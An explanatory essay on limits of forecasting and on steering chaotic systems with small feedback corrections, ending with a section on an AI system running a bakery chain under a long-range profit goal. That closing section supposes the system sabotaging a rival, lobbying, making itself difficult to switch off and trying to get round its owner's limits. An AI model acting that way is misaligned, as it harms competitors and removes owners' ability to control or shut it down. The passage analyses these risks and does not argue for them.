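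In April of the year before a recession, private forecasters predicted it 3% of the time. At that stage, they raised only eight false alarms in 1,153 years without a recession. VoxEU reports that using quarterly data to define recessions more precisely gives similar results. BNN Bloomberg (2019) describes a count with many more recessions, going back to 1988, in which the IMF did worse. Even by the spring of the year in which a recession occurred, the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of them.

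The 3% figure understates what forecasters knew. Recessions occur in about 12% of years. A forecaster with good reason to think the risk had tripled, to 36%, would still be right to give growth as the most likely outcome, and An and colleagues would count that as a miss. A single-number forecast doesn't show this kind of increase in risk, which is why weather services publish probabilities. Forecasters did notice that something was wrong, since they lowered their forecasts between April and October of the year before in 134 of the 153 cases, but they lowered them far too little.

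An and colleagues considered several explanations. Forecasters may have poor data or poor models, or they may fear for their reputations if they predict a recession that never comes. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference to the results. Forecasters also underestimated strong booms, which a fear of announcing bad news would not explain. They take this as some support for the view that the problem is more a lack of information than a lack of incentives, though they do not claim to have settled the matter.

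### Early failure without chaos

It is tempting to conclude from these records that economies must be chaotic. But a very simple economy with no chaos would be just as hard to forecast. Suppose that g is the amount by which growth differs from its long-run average, and that each quarter

g(next quarter) = ½ g(this quarter) + a random shock.

The best forecast for h quarters ahead is g/2^h, and its correlation with the outcome is 1/2^h, which is 0.5 at one quarter, 0.25 at two and 0.125 at three. In a sample of 79 quarters, a correlation has to be at least about 0.2 to be distinguishable from chance. An economist testing this economy would therefore usually find a forecast horizon of about two quarters, the same as in the real data.

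If two copies of the economy start with different growth rates and receive the same shocks, the difference between their growth rates halves every quarter, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln ½, or −0.69 per quarter. The effect of the starting state fades, and the economy has no path dependence either. Forecasts fail because new shocks keep arriving, and measuring the present growth rate perfectly would not make them reliable further ahead.

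Economists can also mistake chaos for random shocks, because a stable model with random shocks may fit data generated by a chaotic model and pass the usual statistical checks. They therefore cannot tell whether real economies are chaotic from a short forecast horizon or from how well a stable model fits. The evidence that shocks spread from large firms and central suppliers is much better than the evidence for chaos, but it does not rule chaos out.

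If outside shocks are the main problem, forecasters should be able to predict further ahead when they know about a shock in advance. Tax changes provide a small test. Japan and the United Kingdom announced several large sales tax changes well before they took effect, and people shifted their spending to avoid the higher rates. Breitung and Knüppel left these episodes out of their main results. When they included them, forecasts of consumer spending in both countries were informative for at least six quarters, compared with at most three without them. Most events that disturb an economy are not announced in advance. To predict growth beyond a few quarters, a forecaster would have to predict those events too, including harvests, bank failures, wars and elections.

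## Forecasts of world politics and of individual lives

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) expect accuracy to decline with lead time, but at different rates for different subjects. This is a middle position, as some writers have concluded that sensitivity to initial conditions makes long-range forecasts of wars, elections and other political events impossible. Testing it is slow because a 25-year forecast can't be scored until 25 years have passed. Sociologists have run quicker tests on individual lives, with far more data on each case.

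### Political forecasts up to five years ahead

In the late 20th century the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists for the probability of political and economic events one, three or five years ahead. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. In their own fields, specialists struggled to forecast more accurately than experts from other fields. For changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating a forecast based only on how often such events usually happen. Accuracy fell the further ahead the specialists forecast, and how quickly it fell depended on the region, the period and the kind of event.

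The book is best known for the claim, repeated by the Long Now Foundation, that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". Tetlock and colleagues say the book did not show this. The book also did not cover forecasts beyond five years.

Tetlock later co-created the Good Judgment Project, which assembled teams for a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Research of this kind, based on short-range questions, suggests that training improves accuracy by 8–12% and selecting the best forecasters, known as superforecasters, improves it by 25–40%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded, and spent more time updating their forecasts. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from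 following the news after a question opened, which does not help someone who has to give a single answer 25 years ahead.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock also asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for much longer forecasts. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if at least one verified test explosion backed it up. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock left out countries like Iceland, whose future was too easy to predict.

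By 2022 he could score all the answers. The Brier score for a single forecast is

(f − x)²,

where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better.

| Subject and lead time | How often change happened | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base rate for every case |
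|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column shows the score for giving every case the frequency in the second column as its probability. This is a demanding standard because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

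Its scores also get worse with lead time, because change becomes less rare and so harder to rule out, and this accounts for part of the forecasters' decline. Measuring skill against the base rate, as weather services measure it against climatology, removes this effect. On this measure, the border forecasts have a skill of about 0.36 at ten years and 0.12 at 25, while the nuclear specialists' skill falls only from about 0.67 to 0.5. These figures are approximate because the scores are rounded. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not. The border specialists gave averages of 37% and 14%.

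The nuclear result is encouraging but is based on very little data. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and only four of the forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 were specialists. They spent about a minute on each country. The significance test counted the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for each country as separate cases, even though one North Korean explosion in 2006 determined the outcome of several of them. The reported chance of less than one in a thousand that the specialists' lead was luck therefore overstates the evidence.

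Averaging the forecasts helped most at 25 years. A more elaborate method designed to combine different people's knowledge did better than a plain average at 5 and 10 years, but slightly worse at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters had distinctive knowledge about the nearer future, but that their disagreements about the distant future were mostly noise.

### Why some slow variables stay forecastable

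A forecaster can know that a country is likely to build a bomb without knowing when. If the chance of an event is f in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

At 4% a year, the chance is 18% over five years, 34% over ten and 64% over 25. At 0.1% a year, it is 2.5% over 25 years. Two countries with these rates look similar over one year but very different over 25, so a longer lead time makes a difference in risk easier to see, provided the difference lasts. Tetlock and colleagues compare this with a structural engineer who cannot say when a house will slide down a hill but can judge how steep the hill is.

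The main causes of nuclear proliferation persist over time. Tetlock and colleagues think four questions may capture most of what the specialists knew: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at risk, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, attacks or offers of help could make it stop. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

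Knowing the causes of border disputes gave specialists no such advantage. One possible reason is that the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics that changes borders.

Population changes slowly for a different reason. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. That was less than 5% above the actual figure of a little over 6 billion. More than half the people alive in 2000 were already alive in 1980, and no small event could have changed their number much.

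None of this shows how likely the events were, because history ran only once. To see how much the results depended on luck, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons after 2008, the specialists' lead would have been slightly larger. But if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average score on that question would have been 0.85, worse than the other forecasters' 0.73, because the specialists had thought war less likely. The absence of a war is weak evidence of which group was right, because even if the risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without one.

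Tetlock and colleagues also extended their error curves beyond 25 years. On these curves, just after 50 years, border forecasts become no better than answering 50% to every question, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts are still better than that after 100 years. This is a weak standard, since anyone who knows that change is rare can beat it. The curves are also based on only three lead times.

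Debating forecasts is a poor substitute for scoring them against outcomes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters debate threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about artificial intelligence in the long run, and neither group persuaded the other much.

### Thousands of facts about each child

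Matthew Salganik, who had worked on the Music Lab experiment, and his colleagues directly tested whether knowing more about the present improves a forecast. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes their test, the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, and had also questioned teachers and tested the children.

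The 160 teams received 12,942 variables on each child, all from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the household lacked money for basic needs. For 2,121 families they could see the outcomes and train their models on them. The organisers kept other families' outcomes secret for scoring. They measured accuracy by

R² = 1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error of predicting the average).

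This is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the average.

The best model for grades had an R² of 0.19, so its typical error was only 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average for every child. Across the six outcomes, the best models were only slightly better than a linear regression on four variables chosen by an expert. The thousands of other variables improved the predictions little, at least for models trained on 2,121 examples, though the grades may still have depended on many of them.

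The six outcomes may have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, predicted 484 from the same study. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Compared with a regression on the single variable most closely related to each outcome, the chosen model raised R² by a median of 0.01. These results come from half of the families, and the team plans to repeat the analysis on the other half.

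A few things were much more predictable. R² reached 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Two facts were enough to predict height as well as the best of the thousands of models did. The child's sex alone gave an R² of 0.33, and adding height at age nine, relative to other children, raised it to 0.62. Like a weapons programme, height at nine is a lasting condition that gives a forecaster most of the information needed.

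### Who will have a child

Larger datasets might contain patterns that a survey of a few thousand families cannot reveal. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers used information up to 2020 to try to predict which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained their models on government registers for about four million people, with family, work, income and housing records going back to 1995. Others used a survey with known outcomes for 987 people in the training set.

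Sivak and colleagues scored the models by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of predicted parents who did have a child and R is the share of actual parents whom the model identified. The best survey model had a P of 91% and an R of 66%, which gives an F1 of 0.76. The best register model had 55% and 64%, or 0.59.

Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1. After two adjustments for this, the survey model scored 0.63, still slightly higher than the register model. When the organisers tested both models on the same people, the register model's squared error was larger. The model built on a small survey did better than the one built on four million life histories, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have a child. A regression on that answer alone scored 0.64 on the original survey test.

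AI methods designed for long records did not change this. One team fine-tuned a large language model on life histories written out as text. Another trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of life events. Both models scored 0.57 on the registers, just below the 0.59 of an established method that combines many decision trees. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

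### What could explain the low accuracy

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, divide a model's expected squared error into two parts. If X is everything on record about a person and Y is the outcome, the error is

average of Var(Y | X) + average of (prediction − E[Y | X])².

One part of the prediction error comes from how much people with identical records differ from one another, which no model can reduce without new variables. The other part comes from how far the prediction is from the true average for such people, which more training cases can reduce. Suppose three children with identical records get grades of 2, 3 and 4, and a model predicts 2.5 for all of them. The average squared error is 0.92, of which 0.67 comes from the differences between the children and 0.25 from the gap between the prediction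 and their average of 3.

A shortage of data affects only the second part, so researchers can test for it by training the same model on more and more people. In the Dutch registers, accuracy hardly improved beyond about 100,000 people, so a shortage of cases is not the main obstacle to predicting births, at least with these methods. A shortage may still matter in the American study. Even if an expert could reduce its variables to 1,000, a model that considered them singly and in pairs would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 children.

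Measurement error can't explain everything either. If random mistakes make up a fifth of the variance in an outcome, even a perfect forecast of the true value has an R² of 0.8. For measurement error alone to explain the R² of 0.19 for grades, mistakes would have to make up about four-fifths of the variance in reported grades. Averaging several answers should cancel some of the noise, and Cantrell and colleagues found that outcomes combining several answers were more predictable, but the median R² for these outcomes was only 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest. Births are also hard to predict, even though the Dutch data record them accurately.

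To look for unmeasured causes, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the American families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. One girl, Lola, had a grade average of 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04. Her grandparents, an aunt and an elderly neighbour had supported her in ways the survey did not ask about. Another girl, Hennessey, had an average of 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71. At age nine she had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the interview revealed physical fights and threats.

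Interviewers can find a plausible reason for almost any outcome once it has happened, so interviews are better at suggesting causes than at proving them. To guard against this, the team had someone who did not know the child's grades lead each interview. They found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts for everyone. A stronger test is to add the missing variable and see whether accuracy rises. In the Dutch survey, removing the questions about intentions made two of the models substantially worse. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people who had both. Unmeasured causes therefore account for part of the error in each dataset.

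Chance accounts for another part. If a couple who start trying for a child have a 5% chance each month of a conception that leads to a birth, they have about 27 months to conceive if the child is to be born within the three-year period. Their chance of doing so is 75%, and asking about their plans would not reveal whether they will be among the other 25%. Sivak and colleagues simulated this chance, along with pregnancy loss and failed contraception, in a population whose intentions were perfectly known. The best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The real models scored lower, so biological chance does not explain all of their error. The simulation leaves out luck in jobs, health and relationships, which would further lower the best possible F1.

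Conception is also a clear case of a tiny event with a large and lasting effect, since the outcome can depend on what happens in a few cells. It is much harder to establish whether lives amplify small events more generally. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, it is plausible that lives are inherently unpredictable over six years. But new events would produce the same low scores even if their effects soon faded, as in the stable economy that receives a random shock every quarter. The interviews include both events whose effects faded and events whose effects lasted. A boy called Charles moved his online schooling to the basement, played video games, and got an average of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother found out. Bella's father died, and she eventually dropped out of school.

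Forecasts of the same outcome at several lead times would help but not be enough, because error grows with time under either explanation. Comparing pairs of people with very similar records would be a sharper test. If small differences grow exponentially, each tenfold reduction in the initial difference should delay separation by the same amount of time, as in pinball. If new shocks drive people apart, the closest pairs should begin to separate at once and at about the same rate as other pairs. The Dutch registers contain enough people to supply many such pairs. But two people with matching records may still differ in ways the registers leave out, and those hidden differences could make amplification look like new shocks.

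## Steering a chaotic system with small corrections

Sensitivity to initial conditions can make a system easier to steer, even though it makes the system harder to forecast. A person balancing a broomstick on a fingertip could not forecast which way it will lean in ten seconds, but can keep it upright for minutes by watching it and moving the finger. Steering a system by repeatedly measuring and correcting it is called feedback control.

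In a chaotic system, small pushes grow just as small errors do. To shift the state by Δ after a time T, a controller needs to shift it now by only about Δe^(−λT), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If T is ten Lyapunov times, that is about 1/22,000 of Δ. Ott (2006) concludes in *Controlling Chaos* that chaos allows control with very little force or energy. But a mistake in the push grows just as fast, so a controller who pushes only once can't steer to a distant state any more accurately than a forecaster can predict one. To steer more accurately, the controller has to correct again before the mistake has grown.

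### Waiting for an unstable orbit, then staying on it

A chaotic system typically has infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are motions that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. Any slight deviation from such an orbit grows, so the system passes close to one, follows it for a while and then moves away. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to keep the system close to one of these orbits by slightly adjusting one quantity, such as a voltage or the flow through a valve.

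The controller first records the system running freely and notes its state each time the system crosses a chosen threshold. An orbit that repeats at every crossing appears as a single fixed point. The controller finds several such orbits and picks the most useful one. The controller also measures how fast deviations from that orbit grow, and how far its fixed point moves when the adjustable quantity changes. These steps don't require the system's equations, and a recording of a single variable can be enough.

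Then the controller waits until the system happens to come close to the chosen orbit. Let x be the deviation at one crossing, a the factor by which it grows before the next, and gp the distance the fixed point moves when the adjustable quantity changes by p. In one dimension, the next deviation is

x(next) = gp + a(x − gp).

Setting this to zero gives the correction:

p = ax / [(a − 1)g].

Suppose a is 2, g is 1 and the system is at 0.01. The controller sets p to 0.02, which moves the fixed point to 0.02, so the system is now 0.01 below it. By the next crossing, the instability has doubled that gap to 0.02, which puts the system at zero, where the original orbit passes. In two or more dimensions, some deviations shrink on their own, so the controller has to cancel only the ones that grow.

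If p may never exceed 0.02, the controller can act only when the system is within 0.01 of the orbit, so weaker control means a longer wait. Ott and colleagues worked out that the average wait is proportional to p* ^(−γ), where p* is the largest change allowed and

γ = 1 + ln a / [2 ln(1/b)].

Here a is the size of the factor by which deviations grow in the unstable direction, and b is the factor by which they shrink in the stable direction. They tested this on the Hénon map, a chaotic system of two variables, using 128 random starting points for each value of the largest correction, p*. For their settings a is 1.92 and b is 0.156, so γ is about 1.18, and making p* ten times smaller lengthens the average wait about fifteenfold. The simulated waits followed this rule well, with some scatter.

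Random disturbances can knock the system off the target orbit, after which it moves chaotically until it comes close again. The system still spends most of its time near the orbit if this happens rarely, but the method fails if it happens often.

Small adjustments can hold a chaotic system on any of a large number of orbits, whereas they can only slightly alter the cycle of a system that has settled into a regular one. Ott gives the example of a chemical reactor whose output varies chaotically. Under suitable conditions, its average output is a weighted average of what it would produce on each of its unstable orbits, so some of those orbits must produce more than the average.

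Experimenters have used the method on lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue. Ditto, Rauseo and Spano gave an early demonstration in 1990 with a metal ribbon that swayed chaotically in a changing magnetic field. They had no equations for the ribbon's motion, but by making small changes to just one quantity they could make the motion repeat every cycle or every two cycles, and switch between the two at will.

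The controller has to measure the system, calculate the correction and apply it before the deviation grows too large. Some systems, such as lasers, can be too fast for this. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, addressed the problem by calculating each correction one or more cycles before it was due. This gives the controller more time but requires a short forecast, and any measurement error grows during the delay.

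### A spacecraft's route to a comet

A controller can direct a chaotic system to a chosen state instead of waiting for it to come near, which specialists call targeting. Ott's example is the spacecraft ISEE-3, which NASA launched in 1978 to study the solar wind from a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. From there, small changes in speed could lead to very different orbits. After the primary mission ended in 1981, NASA scientists proposed sending the spacecraft to the comet Giacobini-Zinner.

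ISEE-3 had too little propellant to reach the comet unaided, according to *ICE Encounter Operations* (Fanelli and Morris, 1985). Robert Farquhar of NASA designed a route that relied mainly on the Moon's gravity. The spacecraft left its station in June 1982, looped around the Earth and Moon for 18 months, and passed the Moon five times. On the last pass, on 22 December 1983, it came within 120 kilometres of the surface, and its speed rose from about 4,800 to 8,000 kilometres an hour. On 11 September 1985, it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

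ISEE-3's last pass by the Moon amplified small differences in its path. If it approached at about 1.3 kilometres a second, a rough calculation shows that passing one kilometre higher would have changed its later velocity by about 0.4 metres a second, shifting its position by more than 20,000 kilometres over the 21 months to the comet. A tiny burn before the flyby could therefore change the spacecraft's course as much as a far larger burn afterwards, but a tiny error could send it just as far off course.

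So the controllers kept correcting the spacecraft's course. LePage's *The ICE mission* counts 37 engine manoeuvres on the way to the last lunar pass, while Space College's *ISEE-3 Mission Description and Resources* counts 15, only four of them planned. The two presumably define a manoeuvre differently. In June 1985, after astronomers around the world had observed the comet for more than two months and improved the estimate of its orbit, the controllers made another large correction. They made two small ones, in July and September, to remove errors left by earlier burns.

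Ott writes that the mission depended on the spacecraft's motion being chaotic. That fairly describes the looping route, though the energy came from the Moon. Chaos let the controllers choose between very different routes while using little fuel.

### How much a controller has to measure

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to keep a system's error from growing without limit. If the error doubles at every step, the controller must receive more than one bit of measurement per step on average, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

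Suppose the controller knows only that the state lies in some interval, and that interval doubles in width by the next step. One bit identifies which half contains the state, which returns the uncertainty to its original size. With less than one bit per step, the uncertainty grows. If errors grow by a factor a at each step, the controller needs more than log₂ a bits per step. For the pinball game's factor of 5, that is 2.3 bits per bounce. Nair, Evans and colleagues proved in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems* that the rule also holds for nonlinear systems near the state where the controller wants to hold them. When errors grow in several independent directions, the required bits add up, so a system with a thousand independent patterns of error that each double daily needs more than a thousand bits a day.

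Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, worked out what happens when every message has the same fixed size. If the error less than doubles, one bit is enough, and the bit need only tell the controller which side of the target the system is on. Suppose the state is within C of the target and random disturbances never exceed B. The controller pushes the system back by aC/2, which leaves it within aC/2 + B. Repeating this brings the bound down to

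B / (1 − a/2).

With B equal to 1, the system stays within 4 of the target when a is 1.5, and within 20 when a is 1.9. When a is 2, the formula gives infinity, because halving the uncertainty only offsets the doubling and the disturbances can accumulate. The messages then need three possible values instead of two, which keeps the system within 3 of the target.

A forecaster who cannot correct the system needs all this information at the start. To forecast 100 steps ahead with an error no larger than today's, the forecaster would have to make the first measurement 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times more precise, which takes 100 extra bits. For a quantity now known to the nearest metre, that means measuring to 10⁻³⁰ metres.

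Over the same 100 steps, the controller also receives at least 100 bits, so feedback does not reduce the total. But the controller can collect them with a crude instrument, a little more than one bit at a time. Its later measurements also detect disturbances that happened after the forecaster's initial measurement, which that measurement could not have captured however precise it was.

Steering a chaotic system with small corrections requires measurements to keep arriving. In *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (2009), Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues studied control over an unreliable link. In a system whose error doubles at each step without correction, each lost message doubles the error and quadruples its square. If the link randomly loses at least a quarter of the messages, the average squared error grows without limit, however precise the remaining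 messages are.

### Steering simulated weather

In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) asked whether small pushes could steer the weather. They used Lorenz's three-equation system of 1963, whose state loops around one of two "wings" and switches between them irregularly. They tried to keep the state on one wing, which represented keeping the weather out of a dangerous pattern.

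One run of the equations served as the real weather. The control program received only noisy observations of it, every eight steps. From these it made three forecasts, each about four loops long. If any of them switched wings, the program nudged the "real" system at each of the next seven steps. It based the direction of the nudges on the difference between a forecast that switched and one that did not. Random nudges had been ineffective.

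The table shows how often this kept the system on one wing for 8,000 steps, or about 107 loops, in 40 attempts per setting.

| Size of each nudge | Share of typical observation error | Share of the system's own movement in one step | Success, observing all three variables | Success, observing only x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.4% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 2.1% | 5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 9% | 97.5% | 100% |
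| 0.1 | 7% | 19% | 82.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 124% | 52.5% | 90% |

Miyoshi and Sun emphasise that nudges of about 3% of the observation error were enough. Observation error depends on the instrument, so comparing the nudges with the system's own movement better shows how strong they were. The program also applied the nudges repeatedly. In the real atmosphere, 5–9% of the natural change in every step, over a large area, could be an enormous amount of energy.

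Larger nudges often worked less well, partly because the program also acted on false alarms, and large unnecessary nudges did harm. Observing fewer variables sometimes improved the results, even though it made the estimate of the state nearly three times less accurate. This is probably because the three forecasts then differed more, so one of them was more likely to show a coming switch in time. The length of the forecasts mattered most. A switch takes about 2.3 loops to develop, and the program rarely succeeded with forecasts much shorter than 2.5 loops.

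These success rates come from a world with three variables. The program made its forecasts with the same equations that generated the "weather", and it could push any variable directly and instantly. Later work has relaxed some of these simplifications:

- Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used a larger system and observed only part of it, with errors. Small nudges could still prevent extreme events.
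- Sawada (2024), in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems*, repeated the three-variable test with a method that calculates the nudges by the same mathematics that forecasters use to correct a forecast with observations. Unlike the original method, it worked without artificially increasing the differences between forecasts.
- *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) applied Sawada's method to a realistic simulation of a tropical cyclone, which it describes as a first.
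- *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) used a neural network to control a mildly chaotic system of eight variables. When a change in the driving force altered the system's behaviour, control brought it back close to the original behaviour, though not exactly onto it.

The cyclone study also identifies a flaw in older simulations of storm control. They compared a storm with and without intervention, and treated the run without it as the truth for longer than anyone could have predicted a real storm, so the controller effectively knew the future. Miyoshi and Sun's design is a fairer test because the program sees only observations. None of this work has yet shown that anyone could steer a real storm.

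### A model, access, speed and force

Control in all these examples relied on a usable model, though not always a set of equations. Controlling the ribbon required only a local description of how deviations grew and how the ribbon responded to adjustments. Steering a storm several days ahead would require a model good enough to forecast both the storm and the effect of the push.

The controller must also keep access to the system, measure it before errors outgrow the available corrections, and push hard enough, with the force needed depending on the goal. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) describes a controller that kept Lorenz's system from falling into an unwanted state despite random disturbances of up to 0.080, using corrections of no more than 0.055. The corrections could be smaller than the disturbances because the controller only returned the system to the nearest of a set of safe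 states, rather than undoing each disturbance. From any of these states, a correction within the same limit would always be enough to return the system to the set after the next disturbance. The limit of 0.055 was about the lowest for which such a set existed.

A system spread over a wide area also needs control points throughout the region. Consider a row of cells in which any disturbance moves one cell east at each step and doubles. A controller at the western edge can cancel whatever enters from outside, but disturbances that start further east never pass that point. If there is a control point every ten cells, a disturbance that starts just beyond one of them grows about a thousandfold before it reaches the next. With points every 20 cells, it grows about a millionfold. In general the growth is

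e^(λd/c),

where d is the distance between control points and c the speed at which disturbances travel. The force needed therefore rises exponentially with the spacing, until the disturbances have grown as large as they can before any controller meets them. Enlarging the region usually adds independent patterns of growing error too, and each of these needs its own share of measurements and corrections. Recent research has begun to consider the control of one region that remains open to its surroundings, as in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026).

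### How much of the world a controller has to know

Feedback can greatly reduce how much of the present a controller has to know. Someone balancing a broomstick does not need to know whether someone two rooms away is about to open a door and cause a draught. The draught matters only when it reaches the broomstick, and then they only need to see the tilt to correct it. Similarly, a controller who can hold a region steady needs to measure the region and what crosses its edges. The rest of the world still affects what will cross those edges later, but the controller can deal with each influence when it arrives.

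Small corrections can steer a chaotic system only if the controller can detect and correct influences after they arrive. If a correction takes ten days to have its effect, the controller has to forecast ten days ahead, and that forecast depends on conditions across the same region as any other ten-day forecast. If a disturbance is stronger than any available correction, such as a star passing close enough to the Sun to displace the planets, only advance warning helps.

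Using less force can also require more knowledge. Miyoshi and Sun's small nudges worked because forecasts spanning four loops gave the nudges time to grow. To divert a real storm over Europe with a small push six days earlier, a controller would first have to forecast the storm, and that forecast depends on the weather more than halfway around the globe. A controller strong enough to act at the last minute would need to know the weather over a much smaller area. The push would also have other effects, and Miyoshi and Sun warn that a state better in one respect may be worse in others. Anticipating those effects elsewhere would again require forecasting weather that the controller does not hold steady.

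Even when we can control one thing, we still have to predict any others that the goal depends on. ISEE-3's controllers could correct the spacecraft's path whenever it drifted, so they did not need to know that path perfectly in 1982. But they could not steer the comet, so they had to know several years in advance where it would be. Astronomers had been observing it since 1900, and its orbit was predictable enough.

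## What follows for an AI system with a distant goal

Suppose the owner of a chain of 40 bakeries puts an AI system in charge and tells it to maximise profit, either for next week or for the tenth year from now. According to one argument, the system's activities would be much harder to confine to the bakeries under the ten-year goal. Later outcomes depend on more of the present world, so a system pursuing one has reason to learn about, or influence, more of the world. If the goal is distant enough, hardly anything is irrelevant to it, and nothing in the goal itself would keep the system's activities within the business.

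Other writers use the same unpredictability to argue that AI systems have less to gain from long-range planning than people fear.

### Next week's profit and profit in ten years

Most of what determines next week's profit is already in place, including the ovens, the leases, the staff and the customers' habits. A heatwave or a closed road could still change it, but most disturbances on the far side of the world can't affect it within a week. Profit in ten years also depends on wheat prices, wages, rival chains, food laws and diets, and events elsewhere can change all of these. The region that profit depends on grows as the goal gets more distant, and in an economy linked by trade it probably covers most of the world well before the ten years are up.

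A wider region does not mean that each present detail matters more. In the stable economy described earlier, where any departure from average growth halves every quarter, an extra percentage point of growth today adds about a trillionth of a point after 40 quarters. Later growth depends almost entirely on shocks that have not happened yet. Those shocks have causes in today's weather, banks and politics, but nobody could predict the shocks from those causes.

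That weakens the claim that a distant goal gives a system reason to learn about everything. Profit in ten years may depend on whether two people meet at a party tonight and later found a rival chain. But the system would gain nothing from the guest list, because it could not tell which of millions of meetings will matter. The stock in each shop and the weather forecast would help it plan for next week, but for the tenth year it would learn more from a few facts that change slowly, such as how many eight-year-olds live near each shop, since they will then be 18.

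Unpredictability also removes most reasons to interfere with small, remote things. If delaying a van by a minute is as likely to raise later profit by £1 million as to lower it by the same amount, the expected gain is zero. The system has reason to act only where it can predict the direction of the effect.

Many such acts take time to pay off. A flour mill that costs £1 million and saves £150,000 a year would cut next week's profit by about £997,000 but add £150,000 to profit in the tenth year. Buying up rivals, lobbying for favourable laws and making the system difficult to switch off could pay off in the same way. A longer horizon therefore widens the range of useful influence, but mainly because investments have time to pay off, which would be just as true in a perfectly predictable world.

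The ten-year goal is harder to confine in the sense that more kinds of activity outside the bakeries would serve it. A system with a short-term goal might also act outside them, since sabotaging a rival's ordering system would raise next week's profit. The owner can limit the system's money, permissions and access whatever its goal is. The argument is a reason to think a system might try to get round these limits, but not that it could.

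### Exact amounts, averages and thresholds

How much a system needs to know also depends on the kind of goal and on whether the system can keep acting. Nobody can predict the chain's bank balance on a given day ten years from now. But a system that still controls the account on that day, and has more than enough money, can easily make the balance exactly £1 million by transferring the surplus elsewhere. The same goal would be hopeless for a system that had to act today and then leave the account alone.

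Averages are easier to predict than single days because good and bad luck partly cancel. If daily profit varies by £10,000 and the days are independent, the average over 3,600 days varies by only about £170. But if a tenth of the variance comes from conditions that affect every day alike, such as a lasting change in diets, the average varies by about £3,200, and including more days barely reduces this.

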